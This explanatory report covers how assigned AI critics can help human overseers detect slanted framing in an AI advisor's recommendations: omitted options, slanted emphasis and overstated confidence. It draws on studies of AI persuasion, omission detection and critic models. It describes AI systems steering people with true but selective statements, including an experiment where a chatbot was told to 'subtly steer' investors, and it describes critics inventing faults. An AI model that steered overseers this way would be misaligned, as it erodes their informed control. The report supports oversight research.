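# Assigned AI critics as a check on how an AI advisor frames a decision

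## How advice can steer without a false statement, and what a critic is assigned to do

An assigned AI critic is an AI model whose job is to look for problems and omissions in another model's advice before a person acts on it. The model that gives the advice is the advisor, and the critic can be a different model or a second instance of the same one. The person is the overseer, who may approve, correct or stop an AI system. The overseer receives the advisor's recommendation first, then the critic's response, and makes the final decision.

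A critic looks for familiar errors, such as a wrong figure, a misquoted document or a bug in a program, among other things. But advice can also mislead when every statement in it is true. An advisor has to choose which options to mention, what to stress and how sure to sound, and these choices make up the framing of the advice. Advice is slanted when its framing pushes towards one option more than the evidence supports, and fair otherwise.

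Framing matters a good deal when the decision concerns an AI system itself. In AI safety, a system is "corrigible" if it cooperates with the people who try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an early statement of what this requires. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The condition about manipulation is there because a working shutdown button does nothing if the system can talk people out of pressing it. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, restates the condition for "operators", a term that better fits an overseer who did not build the system.

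Control therefore depends on information as well as authority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats keeping the developer or user informed as part of corrigibility, alongside keeping them in control. *Human Control* (2023) reviews a shutdown design that removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction it receives, but notes that the design gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. Under that design, an overseer is free to shut the agent down but may have little idea when to do so.

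A rule against deception may not stop an advisor from steering with true statements. Soares and colleagues argued that if designers penalise an agent for deceiving its programmers, but it still gains from shaping their beliefs, it has reason to search for methods that the penalty doesn't count as deception. Truthful but selective advice would be an easy one to find. An advisor with no goals of its own may also give slanted advice, either because an operator instructed it to, as in experiments that give an advisor a hidden goal, or because its training rewarded agreeable and confident answers. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduces the company's published rules for its models, includes avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among those rules, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes a ban on selectively emphasising or omitting key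 perspectives. Such policies set a target for training, but the overseer still has to find out whether a particular piece of advice meets it.

### Three faults of framing

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent write 1,000 changes a month to its software, and human reviewers check every one. The person responsible for the agent asks an advisor whether to drop the review. The advisor offers two options, keeping it or dropping it. It correctly reports that in one month reviewers rejected only 2% of the changes (20 of 1,000) and spent 250 hours on review, at 15 minutes a change. It concludes from that one month that dropping review "is safe".

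The advice omits a third option, which is to review only the 100 of the 1,000 changes that touch security-critical files. This would take 25 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review everything, and would have caught 16 of the 20 changes that reviewers rejected. Reviewing the other 900 changes took 225 hours and produced 4 rejections, or about 56 hours for each. An overseer who sees only the overall figures cannot tell that most of the rejections came from security-critical files.

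The case contains all three faults. An omitted option is a course of action that the advice leaves out and that could change the decision. The second condition is necessary because any advice leaves out countless options that nobody should take. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) offers a usable test in its scheme for judging what AI service agents disclose. The scheme counts information as relevant to a decision if it would change or enable the user's next action, and marks options as undisclosed when an agent mentions one without indicating whether others exist. By that test, the advice on code review fails even though it lists two options, because a reasonable overseer who learned of the third might well take it.

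Slanted emphasis gives true considerations on one side more space or prominence than their weight in the decision warrants. The advisor presents the cost of review as a large total and its benefit as a small percentage, preceded by "only", and leaves out what the 20 rejected changes would have done to the software. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a theoretical study of algorithms that choose which facts to show a decision-maker, also separates selective emphasis from false statement. When the algorithm can only select facts, someone with other aims deceives mainly by not highlighting the most relevant ones, and hardly at all by misstating them. The study also finds that an optimal algorithm sometimes withholds a fact because it would mislead more than it helped. Selecting facts is therefore not a fault in itself, and a critic that demanded every true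 detail would make some decisions worse.

Overstated confidence is certainty beyond what the evidence allows. In a test scenario from *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), stakeholders want a precise forecast of an unstable process, and the AI must choose between an artificially precise number and a range with an explanation. In the invented case, the word "safe" overstates confidence. Twenty rejections in 1,000 changes are compatible with a long-run rate from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and that range (a 95% interval) assumes that the changes are independent and that next month resembles this one. The count also doesn't show how bad the worst rejection was.

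A factual error can be found by checking a single sentence against the world, but finding a fault of framing requires comparing the advice as a whole with the decision and the evidence. A fact-checker could go through the code-review advice line by line and find both figures correct. Overstated confidence is the closest of these faults to factual error, since "dropping review is safe" is a claim that may turn out false, but the advice is overconfident when it is given, whatever happens later. Correcting every false sentence in a piece of advice can therefore leave it just as slanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists biased answers as well as errors among the things that can impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

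### How far advice can move a decision

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured the effect of AI persuasion on a choice with a right answer. Participants in an online experiment set up a savings plan, then chose between two providers of a fund tracking the same fictitious index. Provider A took 2 currency units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3%. For an investor who puts in *x* units per period, the final value is proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with A and (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with B, whatever the index does. A is therefore better up to 66 units and B from 67 upwards. An investor who puts in 100 units does better with B (91.18 against 89.18), but a chatbot promoting A can truthfully say that A charges a third of what B does on every purchase.

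The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and promoted a randomly assigned provider. Its prompt included the investment amount, both providers' fees, and an instruction to "subtly steer" investors towards the assigned provider if they asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided. The prompt also limited answers to three short sentences and ruled out calculations unless the investor asked for them. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally, it picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 trial queries, so lack of ability does not explain the bad advice.

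Of the 300 investors without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The other groups did as follows.

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with the bank's financial interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
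| Lay human advisor on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisor on commission (small exploratory group) | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference, and investors' skill gave them limited protection. Among investors for whom B was the better provider, 87.7% chose it unaided, but 48.4% did so after talking to a neutrally presented chatbot that promoted A. Greubel and colleagues note that some of the unaided successes may reflect a habit of picking the lower management fee, so the 87.7% figure may overstate this group's understanding. Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse provider (3.75 out of 5) than when it promoted the better one (4.08).

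The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of framing. The prompt contained no instruction to lie, but also none against lying, so false statements may account for some of the effect. The chatbot also steered in both conditions, and the 87.2% result comes from the one where its one-sided advice happened to be right. An overseer therefore cannot infer from slanted advice that the recommendation is wrong, or the reverse.

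Larger experiments on political opinion found similar persuasive power and provide more evidence about its source. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

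The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners judged accuracy poorly, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up. Filtering out false claims would leave the true ones, which persuaded about as well. Shorter answers would not solve the problem either, given the effect the Bayreuth chatbot had with three sentences.

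The change in opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That is too late to help an overseer who approved something the same afternoon. In both sets of experiments, the participants were paid members of the public with no responsibility for an AI system, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The results therefore show what deliberate slant can do, but not how often ordinary advice is slanted. Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors by misaligned AI as a danger, but they did not test it.

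It is doubtful whether overseers would notice such steering on their own. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them pairs of answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted an overconfident tone and open bias, but they often missed subtler tactics, such as flattery or padding, or took them for normal behaviour, especially when they were absorbed in a task or doubted their own judgement. They also had a neutral answer for comparison, whereas an overseer normally sees only one piece of advice. A critic can supply part of that missing comparison.

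### Why a general warning is not enough

A critic should improve people's discrimination, meaning that they follow advice more often when it is sound than when it is not. Making people warier of all advice could keep them from following slanted advice so readily, but it would also make them miss good advice.

Suppose that an overseer follows a share *s* of sound recommendations and a share *u* of unsound ones, and that a proportion *q* of all recommendations are sound. In a choice between two options, the overseer's share of correct decisions is *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*). Discrimination is the difference *s* − *u*. If a warning lowers both *s* and *u* by the same amount *d*, discrimination does not change, but the share of correct decisions changes by *d*(1 − 2*q*). This is a loss whenever more than half of the advice is sound. If less than half is sound, ceasing to use the advisor is a better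 remedy than the warning.

The Bayreuth experiment did not include a critic, but its figures can illustrate how one might affect decisions. Investors followed the neutral chatbot 87.2% of the time when its advice was sound, meaning it promoted the better provider, and 65.6% of the time when it promoted the worse one. If half the advice is sound, 60.8% of decisions are correct, slightly fewer than when investors decided alone. A blanket warning that lowers both rates by 20 points leaves that share unchanged. If four-fifths of the advice is sound, the same warning reduces correct decisions from 76.6% to 64.6%. A critic that lowered the rate by 20 points only for unsound advice would instead raise correct decisions from 76.6% to 80.6%.

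False alarms, meaning objections to sound advice, are also harmful. The risk comes with the role, because a model assigned to find fault can nearly always find something to say. In the code-review case, a critic could write that the advisor may be biased and that more data would help. Both remarks would fit almost any recommendation, so they don't help the overseer tell good advice from bad. A more useful objection is that reviewing 100 changes takes 25 hours and would have caught 16 of the 20 rejections. The overseer can check this against the records, and the objection wouldn't apply to advice that had already listed the option.

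## Writing the critic's brief: omitted options, slanted emphasis and overstated confidence

A critic's brief is the written instruction that sets what the critic looks for, what it may read and how it reports. The obvious brief, "Find the problems with this advice", is a poor one. It presupposes a problem, so the critic is likely to come up with one even when the advice is sound. It also directs the critic to what the advice says, when the worst fault may be an option the advice omits. Finally, it doesn't specify how serious a problem must be before the critic reports it to the overseer.

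Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave a model much the same instruction. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fifteen words, a rule such as "contains a double letter" and a proposed list of the words that satisfy the rule, and asked it to criticise and repair the list. When the researchers had deleted correct words, the model restored them 64% of the time. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete, and the difference between those rates could be chance. It did better with wrong words that the researchers had planted, removing 94% of them, though it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists.

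Some briefs make critics more likely to report trivial omissions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) contains a prompt for a model that looks for missing information in medical answers. The prompt has a good output format, which requires an explanation, a level of harm and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each omission, and allows an empty list. But it also tells the model to "find the smallest omission" that could cause even very slight harm, so a model that follows it will seldom return an empty list.

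A brief can also be too lenient. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, had two AI models score medical answers for harmful omissions. One followed a detailed protocol written by a physician, and the other used a short rubric. Of the 551 answers in which the first model found a harmful omission, the second scored 477 (87%) as having none. Two physicians who used the short rubric agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which gave a perfect score to any answer that offered the patient a viable way forward. A critic with that standard would pass most slanted advice, since slanted advice usually offers one workable option. However, the 87% measures disagreement between two AI scorers, either of which could be wrong.

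### Why models notice errors more readily than gaps

Omissions belong at the top of the brief because they can cause most of the harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools on real requests from physicians to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The proportion may differ for advice about AI systems, but the advisor's incentives also favor omissions, because an overseer can catch a false statement but may never learn of a missing option.

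Omissions are also the hardest fault for models to detect. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. A simple program can do this without error. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and models lost points for missing a deleted line or listing one that was still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40.0 on the software changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems and scored at least 86.2 on software. Newer models have since replaced all of these and made the scores out of date, but the difference between insertions and deletions has outlasted them.

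Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. A deleted sentence, unlike a strange one, leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores rose by 41.9% on average across three models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look.

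Chen and colleagues give a second reason, which also applies to human reviewers. A reviewer needs only one check to decide whether a listed item belongs, but must think of a missing item before finding it. Checking every listed item cannot show that the list is complete.

### Turning a gap into a list of checks

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the same weakness in a working application. AI "scribes" listen to medical consultations and draft the notes, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The researchers built 500 notes with one known fault each: 298 omitted a fact from the transcript, and 202 contained something added or altered. They measured how often a checking model scored the faulty note below its correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered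 content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Asking the model directly whether anything was missing did little good. The two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes. In a further test, none of the medical texts had omissions, but some contained wrong statements. Adding a completeness clause to the prompt made the model flag more texts without making it any better at telling good texts from bad. The share of faulty texts flagged rose from 88% to 97%, and the share of correct texts flagged rose from 53% to 73%.

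Two methods worked better, and both replace the open question with a list of facts to check. The first is a pipeline of model calls. One call extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, and further calls check whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The second is a single long prompt containing the same procedure. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, produced this prompt by itself, but the prompt worked only once the model could reason before answering.

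| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes | Cost per note | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 | A verdict |
| Pipeline: list the facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

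The single prompt's 36.9% includes only notes flagged in at least two of three runs. The single prompt catches more and costs less, but the pipeline suits an overseer better because its output identifies the missing fact, which the overseer can look up.

In the study, giving a checking model the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts. Averaging those verdicts lost this benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Two models agreed on the severity of omissions only slightly more than chance would predict until the researchers defined each grade in writing. When the pipeline flagged moderately important missing facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the notes with omissions but also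 flagged 36% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, recommend a pipeline of their own design but also report its weaknesses. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt, so anyone who adopts either method has to reset its threshold on their own material. The pipeline missed all 57 omissions in which the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. It was also worse than the simpler designs at spotting false statements, so it needs an ordinary error check alongside it.

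### Omitted options

Both *AbsenceBench* and the clinical study compare a text with a source. The poem has an original and the note has a transcript, so every missing item exists somewhere in writing. An option that nobody wrote down has no source. The critic therefore has to produce one, and it should do so before it reads the advice, because afterwards the advisor's options are likely to shape its own list. The procedure has five steps:

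1. Give the critic the overseer's question, the limits on the decision and the relevant records, and hold back the advice.
2. Ask what any acceptable option must achieve, and at what cost.
3. Ask for a list of options, including leaving things as they are.
4. Show the critic the advice, and ask whether it compares each option on the list, only mentions it, or leaves it out.
5. Keep an option as an objection only if a reasonable overseer might choose it.

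The first step works best as a separate call to the model that leaves out the advice, since telling the model to ignore the advice is less effective. The prompt should also state the overseer's role and authority. Gringras found that all five models with usable results left out more when a patient asked about a case than when a physician asked about the same case. Claude Opus, for instance, gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a sedative but refused to give one to the patient. The two versions also differed in wording and some details, so the role may not explain the whole difference, but stating it takes only one sentence.

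Criteria come before options in the brief because models seem to be better at writing a rule than at listing everything that satisfies it. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a small model scored 0.26 out of 1 when it had to list the words satisfying a rule, and 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program that the researchers then ran. The prompt had supplied the rule, however, whereas a critic often has to infer an overseer's unstated criteria. Asking for the list repeatedly is a poor substitute, since ten attempts together found at most 55% of the acceptable words and the same models were bad at filtering out the wrong ones. These were small open models answering without time to reason, so a current model might do better.

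A critic can generate options by varying the settings of the decision one at a time: how much, which part, who, when and for how long. In the code-review case, the advisor offered the two ends of one setting, reviewing every change or none. Varying which changes people review leads to the third option, reviewing only those that touch security-critical files. It also leads to weaker options, such as reviewing a random 100 of the 1,000 changes. That would take the same 25 hours but catch, on average, only 2 of the 20 rejected changes, compared with 16 for the security-critical files. A critic with the records can drop that option itself, so the overseer doesn't have to read it.

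Every list of options should include leaving things as they are, because it shows what the other options gain. In their medical test, Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models' recommendations.

The fourth step distinguishes comparing an option from mentioning it because of the 57 omissions that the pipeline missed. A check that only looks for mentions would pass advice that names an option once and never weighs it. No experiment has yet tested the whole procedure on advice. The clinical study supports listing first and checking afterwards, but its list came from a transcript, whereas the critic has to invent its list, which will have gaps.

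### Slanted emphasis

Slanted emphasis is easier to work on because the critic can already see the material. The critic should first restate every relative figure as an absolute one, with its denominator. In the code-review advice, "only 2%" becomes 20 rejected changes a month, or 240 a year at the same pace. The critic should then ask whether the denominator hides a group that matters. Here it does, because most of the rejections came from the security-critical files. The critic should follow the same rule in its own claims. "Security-critical changes are 36 times as likely to fail review" is true, but it sounds more alarming than 16 in 100 against 4 in 900 and gives the overseer less information.

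A second check is to describe the same outcome once as a gain and once as a loss. Each month, dropping review saves 250 hours but lets through about 20 changes that reviewers would have stopped. The advisor mentioned only the gain and left the overseer to work out the loss. The critic should describe every option both ways, including its own. Reviewing only the security-critical files catches 16 of the 20 changes and lets 4 through. If an option looks attractive in one wording and reckless in the other, the overseer should see both before choosing.

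The last check compares how much space the advice gives each consideration with the evidence for it. For each criterion that it wrote before reading the advice, the critic notes what the records show and how much of the advice deals with it. In the code-review case, the advice leaves out the harm that the rejected changes would have done. That omission is worth an objection, since a single change that exposed customer data could outweigh many saved hours.

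If the evidence strongly favours one option, fair advice will spend most of its length on that side, and a critic that demanded equal space would add a slant. The brief should therefore restrict the check on emphasis to considerations that could reverse the choice. Unlike the method for omissions, these checks are based on arithmetic and bookkeeping rather than trials with critics, and nobody has shown how much they improve an overseer's decisions.

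### Overstated confidence

Language models tend to state conclusions more broadly than their evidence allows. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether each summary replaced a statement about a counted group with one about a whole category, turned a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in these ways in 26% to 73% of cases. In a separate comparison on medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by experts.

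Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4o drew broad conclusions more often when told to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when it was simply asked to summarize them, and 80 when the prompt also asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did much better, so the fault is common but not universal. The study compared the summaries with the original text and did not check whether the broader conclusions were true. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to doubt that writing "watch for overconfidence" in a critic's brief will be enough.

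A better instruction tells the critic to write beside each claim of certainty what someone observed, how many times and over what period, and then to restate the claim only as broadly as those observations allow. The code-review advice makes all three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for. It turns one month's count into the claim that dropping review "is safe", which covers all future code changes, uses the present tense and amounts to a recommendation.

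The critic can also work out how large a sample the company would need to support the claim. If *n* independent changes produce no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). So even if none of last month's 1,000 changes would have caused a serious failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 36 serious failures a year at the present pace. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 changes without a serious failure, or two and a half years' worth. Updating the agent would weaken even that evidence, because the earlier changes came from a different system.

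The critic can check some claims against a track record instead of a sample. If an advisor has said "90% sure" 40 times and was right 28 times, those claims have been correct 70% of the time so far. Where nobody has kept such a record, the critic should say so and leave the advisor's stated confidence unchanged. It should also report confidence that is too low, since unsupported doubts can steer an overseer away from a good option.

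### A brief and a critique for the code-review case

The brief for this case has two stages, and the critic completes the first before it receives the advice.

> The overseer must decide whether people should keep reviewing an AI agent's changes to the company's software. She can choose any review policy and reverse it later. In the first stage, you have last month's review log but not the advice. State what an acceptable policy must achieve, then list the policies worth comparing, including the current one, with the hours each would take and the rejected changes it would have caught. In the second stage, you also have the advice. For each policy on your list, say whether the advice compares it, only mentions it or leaves it out. Restate percentages as counts with their denominators, and describe each outcome as a gain and as a loss. Match each claim of certainty to the sample or track record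 behind it. Check the factual statements separately. Report an objection only if it could change her choice of policy or lead her to seek more information first. For each objection, give the evidence, its effect on the decision and your confidence that the objection is correct. Put the most important first. If nothing meets this standard, answer "no material objection" and list the policies you compared.

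A critic that followed this brief might produce the following three objections, with illustrative figures for its confidence.

| Objection | Evidence | Effect on the decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice leaves out a third option: review only changes to security-critical files. | The log shows 100 such changes and 16 of the month's 20 rejections among them. Reviewing them takes 25 hours. | The overseer could save 225 of the 250 hours and still catch most of the rejected changes. | 90% |
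| "Only 2%" lacks the denominator that matters. | Reviewers rejected 16 of 100 security-critical changes and 4 of the other 900. | The low overall rate is a reason to stop reviewing the 900, but not the 100. | 95% |
| "Is safe" rests on one month. | The log covers 1,000 changes and does not record how serious the 20 rejected ones were. | Before dropping any review, the overseer should have someone grade those 20, and should treat the new policy as a trial. | 95% |

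The first two objections rely on the same single month of data as the advice, so they must also pass the third objection's test, and they do. The 95% intervals for that month's rejection rate are roughly 10% to 24% for security-critical changes and 0.2% to 1.1% for the rest. These ranges are far apart, but one month can't show whether the next will be similar.

The critic must give evidence so that the overseer can check each objection against the log, because critics trained to find faults sometimes invent them. It must also state how the objection affects the decision, which filters out remarks that are true but have no bearing on it. The required confidence figure helps the overseer tell a count that the critic read in the log from a guess about next month, but the overseer should give the figure little weight until there is a record of how often such figures were right.

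The critic should answer "no material objection" when the advisor compares all three policies, reports the rejections for both groups of files and says that one month's figures support a trial. The list of policies that goes with this answer lets the overseer see what the critic considered and perhaps notice what it missed. Even so, the answer is weak reassurance. Suppose 30% of the advice omits an option that matters, and the critic does as well as the clinical pipeline did on its test notes. After an objection, the chance that the advice contains such an omission would rise from 30% to about 80%, but after "no material objection" it would fall only to 25%.

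## Choosing a critic that sees what the overseer misses

A critic is useful only to the extent that it finds faults the overseer would have missed. Suppose a batch of advice contains 100 faults, and the overseer spots 27 of them herself. Critic A finds 50, but she had already spotted 25 of those. Critic B finds only 40, of which she had spotted 5. She knows about 52 faults with critic A and 62 with critic B, so critic B helps her more even though it finds fewer faults. The choice of model therefore depends both on how many faults it finds and on whether it shares the blind spots of the overseer and the advisor.

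### How critiques have helped reviewers

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI test of AI critics. The test used summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labellers wrote example summaries, which a model learned to imitate. The labellers then criticised the model's summaries, judged the criticisms it wrote, and corrected flawed summaries. The researchers trained one model on all of this material over several rounds, so it was both the summariser and the critic.

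In the main experiment, reviewers read a summary of a long passage and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for reviewers without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

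Those figures could be inflated if reviewers accepted false criticisms. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record what the flaw was. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with critiques. The summary writers judged 73% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. The critic therefore helped reviewers find more real flaws without making them noticeably less accurate, but even with its help they missed over half of the intended flaws.

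The study also found that a model may recognise a flaw without stating it. The researchers used the model in two ways to pick the better of two summaries. In one, it only scored how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. Scoring led to better picks than critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. But critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension tasks. The model may also have based its scores on clues such as a writer's style, which aren't evidence of a particular flaw.

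An overseer can allow for this gap by asking the critic for both its objections and the probability that the advice contains a material fault. If the critic answers "no material objection" but puts that probability at 60%, she has a reason to consult another critic. Saunders and colleagues did not test this use of the score, so she would have to check it against past cases.

### CriticGPT and the cost of finding more

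Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried a stronger critic on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They built CriticGPT from a GPT-4-family model using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

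Much of the training material was code written by ChatGPT into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this check. Raters could then judge each critique against a known bug. Critics trained without this code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to.

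Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews and gaps in specialised knowledge.

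CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers therefore added a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and selects one by its predicted rating and the number of passages it criticises. Changing the weight given to the number of passages makes critiques longer or shorter, but the researchers did not know which balance was best.

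The best balance for an overseer depends partly on how long an objection takes to check. If checking takes 10 minutes and catching a real fault saves 5 hours of repairs, an objection is worth checking when it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being right. This assumes the overseer checks the objection rather than rejecting the advice whenever the critic objects.

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors the critic's comments as a draft to edit, delete or add to. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than unaided contractors did. The contractors thus filtered the critic's output, but people do this imperfectly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking the output of an AI panel that judges teaching videos caught 44% of the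 errors that the researchers had planted in it and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct output.

### How far the results apply to framing

Of these tests, the misleading summaries are the closest to slanted advice, because their writers intended to mislead and the reviewers had to work out how. Most of the model's critiques also concerned coverage, meaning material the summary should have included. However, an intended flaw could be either a false statement or an omission, so 45% is not a detection rate for framing. The reviewers could also consult the original passage, whereas an overseer may have no document that lists the missing option.

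Code bugs are further from framing because they have a definite answer. Whether a program opens a forbidden file is a matter of fact, but whether an omitted option matters depends on what the overseer wants. CriticGPT showed some ability outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The difference may arise because the critic picked out worse answers, but its critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to lower their ratings.

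A more recent paper, *Tampered ML* (2026), gives some reason for caution about framing. It asked frontier models to choose between two designs for a machine-learning experiment that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. They also favoured specific and conventional designs, even when those features contained the flaw. Slanted advice can have the same appeal. In the code-review case, "2%" and "250 hours" are exact, correct and easy to accept, so a critic with this weakness might not ask which group of files the percentage hides.

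### Whether people judge more accurately

Finding more flaws does not guarantee a better decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is one of the best tests since CriticGPT because it measured the accuracy of people's final judgements. Online participants judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The study's AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. However, it was a fact-checker and was not instructed to find fault.

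The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident and less accurate than people. Unaided participants judged 69.3% of them correctly, and those who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly. Participants who also saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not do significantly better than unaided participants.

Splitting the results by whether the assistant was right shows why. Quotations raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Adding its reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but participants then did worse than unaided ones when it was wrong. In this report's terms, the quotations improved discrimination, while the verdicts mostly made people follow the assistant. This favours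 a critic that can search and quote the records over one that only argues well.

The benefit disappeared in a later round, when participants had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with confidence scores made people less accurate. An overseer who decides similar cases every week may likewise stop benefiting from a critic that helped her at first.

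There is also some evidence that people can judge a critique better than the model that wrote it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, which a small model answered correctly 46.09% of the time. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.12% of the time. Those who critiqued the AI's critiques were right 56.25% of the time, 8.59 percentage points higher than the AI's own critiques. These questions have definite answers, so the result may not hold for a dispute about emphasis.

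### Why questioning the advisor is not enough

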